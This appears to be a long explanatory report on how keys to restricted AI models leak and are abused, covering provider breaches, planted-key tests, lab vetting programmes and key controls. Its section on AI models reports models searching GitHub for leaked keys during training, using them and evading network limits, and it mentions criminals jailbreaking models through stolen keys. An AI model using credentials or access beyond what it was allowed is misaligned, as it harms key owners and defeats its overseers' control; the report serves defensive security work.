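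Comet, the company behind the testing platform Opik, lost 29 of its own OpenAI and Anthropic keys between 24 and 26 October 2026. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) relays Comet's explanation that an intruder entered some of Comet's internal test workspaces with an API key from an inactive user account. That user account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in Opik's settings for AI providers let the intruder extract the 29 keys.

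Comet has not published the exact method, but its fix suggests one. Opik now requires users to re-enter the saved key whenever they change the address to which it sends model requests. Before the fix, a user could apparently change the address without re-entering the key, so an intruder could have made Opik send the key to their own server. Hiding the key in the dashboard wouldn't have prevented this.

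Comet says the intruder took no customers' keys. It learned of the breach from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity, so providers can sometimes detect misuse before the key's owner does.

According to SecurityWeek, attackers compromised an internal AWS account at Braintrust, another platform for testing AI applications, and probably gained access to the organisation-level keys that customers use to call AI models. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and told customers the next day. It knew of at least one affected customer, but advised all customers to replace those keys.

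A breach may put only some customers at risk. In October 2026, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, said that intruders might have obtained AI provider keys belonging to 1.4 per cent of the users of its Console service. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the company told those users to revoke the keys. Composio (2026), which connects agents to other software, says in its notice that it responded to a breach in May by deleting every customer API key created before a cut-off on 22 May. Customers then had to make new keys to restore service.

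These services concentrate risk, but they do not necessarily cause more keys to leak overall. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing a key in a given year. On average, ten lose one, probably on different days. If all 1,000 instead depend on one service with a 1 per cent annual chance of a breach that exposes every key, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 keys leak at once, in about one year out of a hundred. In practice the risk is probably higher, because most companies also keep their own copy of the key, and a service holding 1,000 keys is a more attractive target than a company holding one.

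An evaluator who connects a pre-release key to such a tool also gives the key to a company the lab may never have vetted. The lab's agreement with the evaluator may forbid this, but the lab might not notice, because the tool's requests use the evaluator's key.

### Keys planted as bait

Researchers test how quickly thieves use leaked keys by leaking some on purpose and monitoring them. At least five such tests since 2024 have used AWS credentials. AWS credentials can give access to AI models as well as storage and computers, because Amazon sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service.

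In 2024, the security company Permiso left a key to a working Bedrock account in a file on GitHub, SC Media reported. Entro, another security company, put keys on GitHub, Pastebin (a text-sharing site) and Reddit. The keys worked but had strict limits, according to Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild*. In the largest of the five tests, described in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put one live key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours.

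The other two tests used decoy servers with keys in their configuration files. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) covers five days of activity in May on a server that resembled AI infrastructure. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), covers a small group of decoys in August and September. The keys on these servers were honeytokens, fake or powerless credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them.

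| Test | Where the keys were | When the clock started | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso, 2024 | GitHub | Key posted | "Within minutes" |
| Entro, 2025 | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Key posted | 9 minutes at the fastest, 17 on average |
| CyberDesserts, May 2026 | Decoy AI server | Thief read the file | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Codatus, June 2026 | 75 GitHub repositories | Repository became public | 6 minutes at the fastest, usually about 8 |
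| hrbrmstr, August and September 2026 | Decoy servers | Thief took the key | 10 seconds, on two occasions |

The reported times range from seconds to minutes mostly because the measurements start at different points. Those on GitHub include the time a thief took to find the key. On the decoy servers, timing starts once the thief has the key, which leaves out how long the file sat unread. The "90 seconds" in CyberDesserts' title is therefore not the full time from a key's exposure to its use.

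Finding a leaked key on GitHub seems to take at least a few minutes. In the Codatus test, outsiders used none of the 15 keys that were public for only 60 seconds, though peternovakdev, who ran the test, had expected that to be long enough. peternovakdev thinks the visitors were repeatedly checking GitHub's public feed of new activity, and that new repositories appear there after a delay. The busiest visitor used keys from 32 of the other 60 repositories, so outsiders found at least half of the keys that were public for longer.

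### What the visitors did

Outsiders used Codatus' keys 139 times, mostly to check whether they worked. In 134 of those uses, they only asked AWS which account the key belonged to. The other five uses came from a single machine, which listed the servers and databases in the account. Some of the outsiders may have meant no harm, since eight of the checks came from a machine running TruffleHog, the same tool that Demir and colleagues used for research.

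Those who tried Entro's keys showed more interest in AI. One looked up how much the account was spending, presumably to judge what it was worth. Another checked nine times which AI models were available. After such checks, they tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had withheld permission.

The thief that hrbrmstr observed made 19 attempts to run Amazon's cheapest model ten seconds after taking the key. That looks like a test of whether the key could run models at all, since a thief who wanted a high-quality model would have chosen a different one. The same script searched the decoys for the credential files of several AI coding tools and of OpenAI's and Anthropic's software. This suggests that thieves deliberately look for AI companies' keys, rather than just finding them while looking for cloud accounts.

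The 90-second delay may come from passing the key along, since in five of the six fast cases the machine that first used the key was not the one that read the file. CyberDesserts argues that the delay gives thieves time to assess what a key can do, but that can't be right, because it defines the period as ending with the key's first use. One visitor did spend about six minutes testing storage, email and notification services, but only after that first use.

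In a case that Sysdig investigated, attackers found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights within eight minutes. They then used 19 identities in the account, ran AI models through Bedrock and started expensive machines for training models.

### How much time is left for a response?

A person has almost no chance of revoking a leaked key before its first use. AWS typically delivers its activity log 5 to 15 minutes after an event, according to CyberDesserts, so even someone watching the log constantly would see the first use too late. Automatic protection was even slower in the Codatus test, where the first thief needed only six minutes to use an exposed key. GitHub detected the keys and reported them to AWS, which removed their dangerous permissions 4.5 to 9 hours after the exposure.

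However, serious damage can come long after a key's first use. Someone tried Permiso's key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts. Revoking the key even a week after it leaked would have prevented most of the use.

The thief who took METR's key used about $1,200 of credits an hour on average, so revoking a key within an hour limits this kind of harm nearly as well as revoking it instantly. Revoking within an hour helps much less when the key is for an unreleased model, because the first few requests can do the damage. After such a leak, the owner should assume that someone has used the key, even if they revoked it quickly.

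People can keep using a leaked key after the exposed page is taken down. In the Codatus test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again. CyberDesserts recorded uses at least 17 hours after it had shut down its server, from machines that had never visited the server. The original thief must have passed the key to others or spread the work across several machines.

### Would a key to a restricted model be used as quickly?

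None of the five tests planted a key from an AI lab, let alone one that gave access to a restricted model. AWS keys are unusually convenient to steal because they have a recognisable format, thieves can check whether they work with a standard request, and there are established ways to make money from the accounts behind them.

The scanning tool TruffleHog can recognise and test OpenAI's ordinary API keys, and Anthropic's have a distinctive beginning. If a key to a restricted model has the same format as the lab's other keys, thieves' automated scanners will probably collect it just as fast. The thieves might not realise at first that the key gives access to a restricted model, but one who lists the models it can use, as one of Entro's visitors did, may see an unfamiliar name.

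Most automated thieves would presumably pass over a token for a private relay, such as METR's internal proxy, because scanning tools may not know its format and it is of little use outside the organisation's network. The likely thief is somebody who already knows what the token is for, such as a former contractor or an attacker who has been reading the organisation's messages. Such a theft could take days or never happen, but the thief would be more determined and know more.

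An unfamiliar key format also makes leaks harder for defenders to catch. GitHub automatically reported the planted AWS keys to Amazon because it could recognise them. If a scanner doesn't know a key's format, the leak may go unreported. A lab could test whether its own formats hinder attackers more than defenders by planting keys that grant no access, which would take little effort.

### Who buys stolen access?

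KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that criminals were using stolen cloud credentials to run sexualised AI chat services and sell access to them. Some of the chats involved child sexual exploitation. The operators used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The owners of the stolen credentials got the bill. Cabra describes a similar case in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole API keys from Microsoft's customers, bypassed the models' safety controls and produced illicit images for profit.

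Sellers of stolen access can use a relay, which forwards buyers' requests to the model under someone else's credentials. The buyers never see the stolen key, and the provider sees requests from the relay instead of the buyers. The web page that opened Sora to the public in 2024 was also a relay, although the artists who built it charged nothing.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related practice, in which open-source projects turn free access meant for people using a website or app into an API for other programs. They found 513 such projects, which drew on 64 AI services by 1,588 different paths. Developers created 93 per cent of the projects in 2026. Of the 62 services with available terms of use, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

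Hou and colleagues' study is useful mainly as evidence of how easy relays have become to build. On 304 of the paths, the software could choose among several accounts or switch between them, which spreads the traffic and keeps each account under its limit. On 298, it could import and save login credentials. Someone with a stolen key could adapt this software instead of writing a relay from scratch. The study's figures do not measure how much stolen access is for sale, because it excluded paths that relied only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, and much of the free access came from accounts the users had opened themselves.

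Access to a restricted model should sell for more than access to a public one, at least to buyers who want what its safeguards would normally block. But it would be harder to sell openly, because the developer would quickly learn of any advertisement and, with only a few dozen organisations allowed to use the model, could check each one's traffic. A careful seller would therefore offer access privately to a few buyers, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of the sale. So the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that such sales don't happen.

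### AI models that look for keys themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training and used them. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports that the company published this with five other accounts of misbehaviour, including cases where models uploaded data to public places or got around limits on their network access.

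AI agents can now find exposed keys too, as can the thieves and researchers who already scan public code. An agent may use a key because it helps with a task, with no plan to sell access or run up a bill. The key's owner may find this use harder to recognise, since it need not follow the pattern of quick checks recorded in the planted-key tests. The person running the agent may also be responsible for a theft without knowing about it.

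Keys within an agent's reach are easier to find than keys on GitHub, as the theft from METR showed. An evaluator who runs agents on a machine that holds a key to a restricted model should assume that the agents can read the key and that one might use it.

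## How do labs decide who gets access, and what does strictness cost?

A lab can limit leaks by giving access to fewer people and vetting them first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a programme to vet users of their strongest cybersecurity models. These programmes are the best-documented admission systems for restricted models. Outside evaluators such as METR get access through separate agreements with each lab, and most of the terms are private.

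### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the process for an organisation:

1. An administrator submits a form describing the organisation and the defensive work it has in mind.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the named contact and checks that the business is what it claims to be.
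3. OpenAI runs its own checks on whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.
4. OpenAI decides which tier the organisation gets, and confirms the users, models and accounts that the approval covers.
5. An owner at the organisation switches the access on for particular people or projects.

Paying more doesn't help, since OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

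The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, including bypassing a login and chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

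The gap is so large because Blue turns off the filters around Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, while GPT-5.6 Cyber was trained to refuse less. For this kind of attack, a stolen Red login is therefore much more useful than a stolen Blue login, which is only slightly more useful than an ordinary account. The test is weaker evidence of how often Blue obstructs honest users, because it consists entirely of the kind of requests that Red is meant to allow.

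Newer models need the higher tier. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards stay in place under Blue and are relaxed only under Red. This is likely in part because the Astra family is more capable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) implies that Astra had passed the "High" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework, which GPT-5.6 Cyber reached but did not pass. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is limiting GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers at first because of what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained the model to stay within the scope its users set. That training should help prevent the model from overreaching, but it should help less against a thief who lies about what is authorised.

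Individuals can apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, so either the rule has tightened or the earlier description was imprecise. Under the current rule, an independent researcher normally cannot get access to the newest models with fewer refusals.

OpenAI's terms for organisations, written under the programme's older name, make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved account, keys and user names. The customer may not share them with outsiders and must report any suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap on the amount. This liability gives companies a strong reason to guard their keys, but it also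 gives small companies a reason not to apply, even if they are careful.

### Anthropic's invitations and applications

Anthropic first gave access by invitation. About 50 partners joined Project Glasswing in April and could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or three cloud companies' platforms, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

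Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos models themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that allow different amounts of attack work. Even a self-employed bug hunter on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest tier. Six months before applications opened, Anthropic had judged the first Mythos model too risky for anyone outside a few dozen organisations. The change is only a partial reversal, because the models in the lowest tier still refuse many requests.

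| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, patch checking | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security testing | Enforced single sign-on |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, checking reported flaws | Multi-factor login, API keys that last at most seven days |
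| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids or interbank systems | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices |

An organisation gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

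Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and physical damage, among other things, at every tier. Using Claude for security work for clients requires separate approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic's rules on API keys in the upper two tiers seem to conflict. Applicants must attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the set-up instructions for Anthropic's developer console require API keys to be turned off. Perhaps the first rule covers the organisation's keys in general and the second applies only to the part of its account with restricted access. Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

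### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's equivalent serves selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber inside CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes fixes. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions due diligence checks and says use is limited to defence and research. ThreatCluster's *Google launches Fairwind Program for advanced cyber defense*, a news summary, says the program launched on 2 September 2026 with over 650 partners. If that figure is right, Google began with about three times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June.

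### Tying a login to a vetted person

Checking someone's passport is of little use if another person can then log in as them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing from login security. Identity proofing links a real person to an account, which OpenAI does using a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the person's device. A passkey then protects the account at each later login.

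A passkey is a login credential based on a private cryptographic key that the user never types. The website sends a fresh challenge, and the user's device checks that the site is the real one before signing the challenge with the key. A fake login page therefore gets nothing it can use, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. If the key is stored in a physical device, a thief also can't copy it remotely.

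On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting built on passkeys. It turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, and it shortens login sessions. A user who has lost every passkey must use a single-use recovery key and then wait 48 hours, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. Support staff cannot reset the password or remove the setting. This blocks two common attacks, hijacking the victim's phone number and persuading a help desk to reset the account. However, an honest user who loses every passkey and recovery key may lose the account for good.

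From 1 June, OpenAI required the setting for individuals using the most capable and permissive models in Trusted Access for Cyber. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on, the one login staff use for all their work software, resists phishing. OpenAI then announced that individuals would need a physical security key from 1 September, with existing users given until 1 October to comply. This rule applies only to individuals, and organisations follow a separate process, although Yubico (2026), which sells such keys, described it as covering all members of the programme.

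OpenAI begins the identity check only after the account is secure. It accepts only keys that can prove their model at registration and whose private key cannot leave the device. According to OpenAI, a user who turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose access and must verify their identity again. That seems right, since someone else could have taken over the account while its login was weaker.

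The hardware rule has a gap because only one of a user's two required login methods has to be a physical key. The other can be a passkey that a phone or password manager copies between devices. Such a passkey still resists phishing, but a thief who takes over the account that syncs it might get in without the physical key.

Identity checks can go wrong too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed some individuals' Blue access and asked them to apply again. The company said the error was its own. It is unclear whether anyone unsuitable had gained access.

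### What a passkey leaves open

Passkeys would probably not have prevented any of the six known incidents, in which people left keys exposed, misfiled transcripts or, apparently, shared their own legitimate access. They do stop the phishing and stolen-password attacks that METR saw in May, and those attacks are common enough to justify the trouble of using passkeys.

API keys are the largest gap, because software that sends a key with its request bypasses the login page, however strong the login is. Turning on OpenAI's setting signs the user out of every device, but an API key issued earlier is a separate credential and would presumably keep working. A passkey also doesn't protect session tokens from malware, although shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token is useful.

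An insider with a hardware key can still share access by logging in and running a relay for friends or customers, as the Sora testers did with their tokens. Yubico argues that hardware keys disrupt the trade in compromised accounts. They probably do make accounts harder to resell, since a seller might have to mail the key to the buyer, but someone selling the model's answers could keep the key.

Large partners are a problem because the lab mostly vets the organisation, and the organisation chooses the people. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that Anthropic grants the programme to the organisation, which assigns it to a group of its users. OpenAI's rule for individuals relies on a technical check of the physical key. For organisations, much of the evidence is a signed statement, and Advanced Account Security isn't available for company-managed accounts.

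Anthropic's caps on user numbers reduce this risk. In the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one of 5,000 users would let an outsider in over a year was about 63 per cent. With 75 users, it would be about 1.5 per cent. But the cap applies to each organisation, so 67 organisations with 75 users each would have about 5,000 users in total, and the combined risk would again be about 63 per cent.

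OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company uses them together with its other safeguards.

### What strictness costs

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners. Everyone else had to defend themselves with weaker or more heavily filtered models. Anthropic also expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, each month of restricted access leaves defenders less time to use the best tools before comparable models are available elsewhere.

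Strict access controls also hinder researchers in other fields. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that its Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development questions while Anthropic was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government. Biologists and chemists had to use the less capable Opus models.

Outside evaluators often need the things a lab has most reason to protect, and the verification programmes don't fit their work well. Daybreak is for an organisation's internal security work. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards in place, so it is no use to someone testing whether a model could help make a pathogen. Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it would prioritise in later rounds of Glasswing, but it did so two months after the first companies had received the model.

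Delay alone can prevent an evaluation. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says reviews are currently taking longer. Even a two-week review, if it started when the model became available, would have outlasted the one-week outside test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Security also costs small groups more per person. Background checks, managed computers and network controls take time to set up however few people use them. If they cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), a company of 100 would pay $600 per person and a group of three would pay $20,000 per person. Anthropic makes some allowance for size by letting a small testing firm without formal accreditation offer at least two certified testers and a redacted example of its work instead. The firm must also have been registered for at least a year, which rules out a new group however good its people are.

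If labs apply such rules to evaluators without adjustment, there will probably be only a few evaluators, all large, well funded and dependent on the labs' goodwill. A lab could also cite security to avoid an inconvenient test, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was real. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI but not from similar American bodies, and the AISI's security may not have been a factor.

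### Can evaluators get deep access safely?

Tiers are the simplest answer. Much testing needs only the public model with higher rate limits, and a small group can do that without guarding anything very sensitive. The lab can keep its strictest conditions for unreleased models and hidden reasoning. OpenAI has made a similar adjustment for its customers. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of its rules, told them to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. They can now limit the access to one project, which is less work for them, but more depends on the project settings.

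Information barriers like METR's reduce the number of people who can lose a sensitive key. They suit an organisation like METR better than a group of four, where everyone may be working on the same evaluation.

Labs can also share a model's results without giving access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic's code-scanning product works this way. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme in which approved companies build the restricted models into their own products and services. This could spread the defensive benefits widely without issuing many more keys, although a badly built product would give people another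 indirect way to misuse the model. Results alone do little for evaluators, who have to steer the model themselves to learn how it behaves.

For them, the closest equivalent is to work on the lab's premises, or remotely on a machine that the lab controls. The evaluator logs in with a physical key and sends whatever prompts they like, while the API key stays on the lab's side. A small group then needs far less security of its own. But the evaluation is less independent, because the lab may be able to watch the tests as they run and learn the questions, which spoils them for the next model. The evaluators' own software may also not work there. A contract could limit what the lab looks at, but the evaluator would have to trust the lab to keep to it.

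A controlled environment seems worth its drawbacks for short tests of the most dangerous versions, such as a model without its safeguards. For long evaluations that depend on the evaluator's own tools, remote access through a proxy like METR's is probably the better compromise.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to protect their models against unauthorised access and theft, and to state which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand.

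The same chapter of the code commits companies to using qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a search finds none or when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluation teams should have adequate access, which can include the model's hidden reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code therefore requires companies to keep models secure while also giving evaluators deep access. But companies still choose their evaluators, so no particular group can demand access.

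California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased model weights and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they must follow what they publish. They must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

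California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. A stolen key to an unreleased model gives no access to the weights, so a lab might not have to report the theft on that ground.

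## How can a credential be made less useful to a thief?

Even when a company vets its users and protects their logins with passkeys, anyone who copies an API key can use it. AI companies therefore offer settings that restrict which models a key can access, where it works, how much can be spent with it and how long it lasts. Some of these settings limit a thief much more than others, but none makes a stolen key worthless.

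OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document these controls for ordinary customers but publish little about which ones they impose on partners who get a model before its release. The cyber programmes are a partial exception, since OpenAI requires an approved address list for GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic limits keys to seven days. The public can't tell which controls, if any, an outside evaluator's contract requires.

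### Checking the model as well as the key

The most important control for a restricted model is probably the entitlement check, in which the server checks whether the account may use the requested model. If the check works, a thief with a key from an ordinary account can use only ordinary models, even if they request the restricted one by name. A key stolen from an approved account still gives access to the restricted model.

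The developer has to run this check, but customers can add a narrower one. OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform* describes two kinds of model list that a customer can set for each project. An allowlist permits only the models on it, while a denylist permits every model available to the organisation except those listed.

The choice between an allowlist and a denylist matters most when OpenAI gives the organisation a new model, because a project with a denylist can use it immediately, while one with an allowlist can't until someone adds the model's name. A partner that expects early models should therefore put allowlists on all its projects, including those unrelated to the early models. A thief with an administrator's key could still edit the lists.

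### Secret names and addresses

The Discord group that reportedly used Mythos Preview guessed its location from Anthropic's naming habits. Kyars (2026), in a blog post about the case, argues that a correct guess on a well-designed system should produce only a refusal, such as error 404 (not found) or 403 (forbidden). Error 404 is slightly better because it doesn't confirm that the model exists. Anthropic already does something like this for workspaces, which customers use to divide their accounts. If someone requests a workspace they can't use, Anthropic returns the same "not found" message as for one that doesn't exist.

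Predictable model names are easy to guess. Suppose a lab names each model with a product name and a date, and an outsider can think of 10 likely product names and 90 likely dates. A script could try all 900 combinations in a few minutes.

A long random model name would stop people from guessing the name, but it would still be a poor control. Every request has to contain the name, and users wouldn't treat it as a password, so it would end up in their code, settings files and logs, which are the places keys leak from. Everyone with access would also share the same name, so the lab couldn't withdraw it from one partner without changing it for all of them.

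Model names also leak in other ways. Fortune first learned of Mythos because a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

### How Google's Maps keys came to open Gemini

A key can gain new powers without anyone reissuing it. The best-documented example involves Google. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by Truffle Security in February 2026, explains that Google had told developers for over a decade that keys for services such as Maps were not secret. Google instructed Maps developers to paste the key straight into the web page, and used it to identify which project to bill.

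Gemini, Google's family of AI models, accepted keys in the same format. The problem arose in three steps:

1. A developer created a Maps key and put it on a public website, as instructed.
2. Months or years later, a colleague switched on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps for a prototype.
3. The old Maps key now worked for Gemini too, and Google didn't warn anyone.

This happened because new keys were "unrestricted" by default. An unrestricted key worked for every service switched on in its project, including services launched after the developer made the key. Anyone could copy the key from the page's source, run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

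Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. One had been on the website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The count covers keys a thief could have used, whether or not anyone did.

Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December 2025, after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own sites. Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, as Google confirmed on its developer forum, almost seven months after the original report. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes a further plan to replace standard keys with "auth keys" by September, each backed by a service account and limited to Gemini by default.

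A partner's old keys could give access to a pre-release model if a lab switches the model on for the partner's whole account. The lab can prevent this by storing a fixed list of permitted models with each key, but someone then has to update the lists for each release.

### Separate projects and service accounts

Dividing an account into projects (OpenAI's term) or workspaces (Anthropic's) limits what a thief can do with one key. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that each request runs in exactly one workspace and can use only that workspace's files, request batches and other resources. If an evaluator gives every evaluation its own workspace and keys, a thief who steals one key can use that workspace's models and read its files, but not the files from other evaluations.

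A stolen key is limited to one workspace only if the customer confined it when creating it. With an unconfined key, the sender names a workspace in each request, so a thief can use any workspace its owner can. An administrator's unconfined personal key is the most damaging to lose, because it carries the administrator's own permissions and Anthropic also accepts it for managing the organisation. A thief could apparently use it to change who belongs to the organisation as well as to use its models.

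OpenAI's projects have a similar weakness in their defaults. OpenAI describes a project as a workspace for keys, files and other resources, with roles that apply only inside it. But *Assign API Key Permissions* says a key belonging to a person gets full permissions unless its creator chooses a restricted set. Most people creating a key in a hurry will keep the default.

Giving each program its own service account limits what a stolen key can open only if that account has narrower permissions than the one it replaces. Even with the same permissions, though, separate accounts let a team see which program's identity the thief used and shut off that program's access without stopping the others.

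At Anthropic, a service account's key keeps working after the person who created it leaves. Long-running programs need this, but it also means that a contractor who kept a copy of the key still has access after leaving. The team should therefore replace any service account key that a departing contractor could have seen.

### Restricting where a key works

An IP allowlist is a list of internet addresses from which a provider will accept an account's requests. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* gives the details of its version:

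- A list can hold up to 50 entries, each of which is a single address or a range.
- A change can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.
- A project's own list replaces the organisation's list, and OpenAI does not combine the two.
- The list covers API requests but not logins to OpenAI's developer website.

The third rule lets a company give the project with a restricted model a much tighter list than the rest of the organisation. But it also lets a project loosen the organisation's limit. If the company limits the whole organisation to two office addresses, and one project then switches on its own list with a wide range of addresses for cloud machines, the office limit no longer applies to that project.

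Because of the delay, a customer has to set up the list before a key leaks. In the tests with planted keys, thieves often made their first attempt within ten minutes of exposure, so turning the list on after a leak may be too late.

Thieves can still use the key if they can send requests from an approved address. If METR had put the server from its March theft on an allowlist, the attacker, who had a way to log back in, could have sent requests from it. A thief may also be able to rent a machine with an approved address if the allowlist includes a wide range that belongs to a cloud company. A /16 range, for example, covers 65,536 addresses.

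Allowlists work well for organisations that send all their traffic through one fixed IP address, such as a proxy, but poorly for scattered individuals. An allowlist would probably have blocked the web page that opened Sora to the public, because the page ran on Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have struggled to maintain an allowlist for hundreds of artists working from home connections.

Anthropic offers IP allowlists to organisations on its Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, administrators send their IP addresses to their Anthropic contact, and Anthropic then checks the source address of every authenticated request.

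TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. Mutual TLS is a stricter check that requires the client to do so too. The client presents a certificate, a signed document that links a public key to a name, and proves that it holds the matching private key without sending that key.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that a program must present a certificate as well as the API key, so someone who has only the key can't use the account. Customers have to upload a trusted certificate, which OpenAI uses to check their programs' certificates, and then activate it. OpenAI doesn't enforce the check until the certificate is activated, so a team that only uploads it might wrongly think it is protected.

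An attacker who controls the machine can often copy the private key along with the API key, particularly if both are in ordinary files. OpenAI also checks the certificate and the API key separately, without requiring that they belong together. A contractor with a valid certificate of their own could therefore use a colleague's stolen API key, unless the customer has set filters that limit which certificates each project accepts.

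Stolen certificates are also awkward to cancel. OpenAI doesn't check certificate authorities' published lists of revoked certificates, so the customer has to wait for the certificate to expire, exclude it with a filter, or deactivate the trusted certificate behind it. Deactivating the trusted certificate also cuts off every other program that relies on it.

### Spending and rate caps

In February 2026, a thief ran up a bill of about $82,314 in two days on the Gemini key of a three-person company in Mexico. The company normally spent about $180 a month, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. How the key got out is disputed. Google maintained that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

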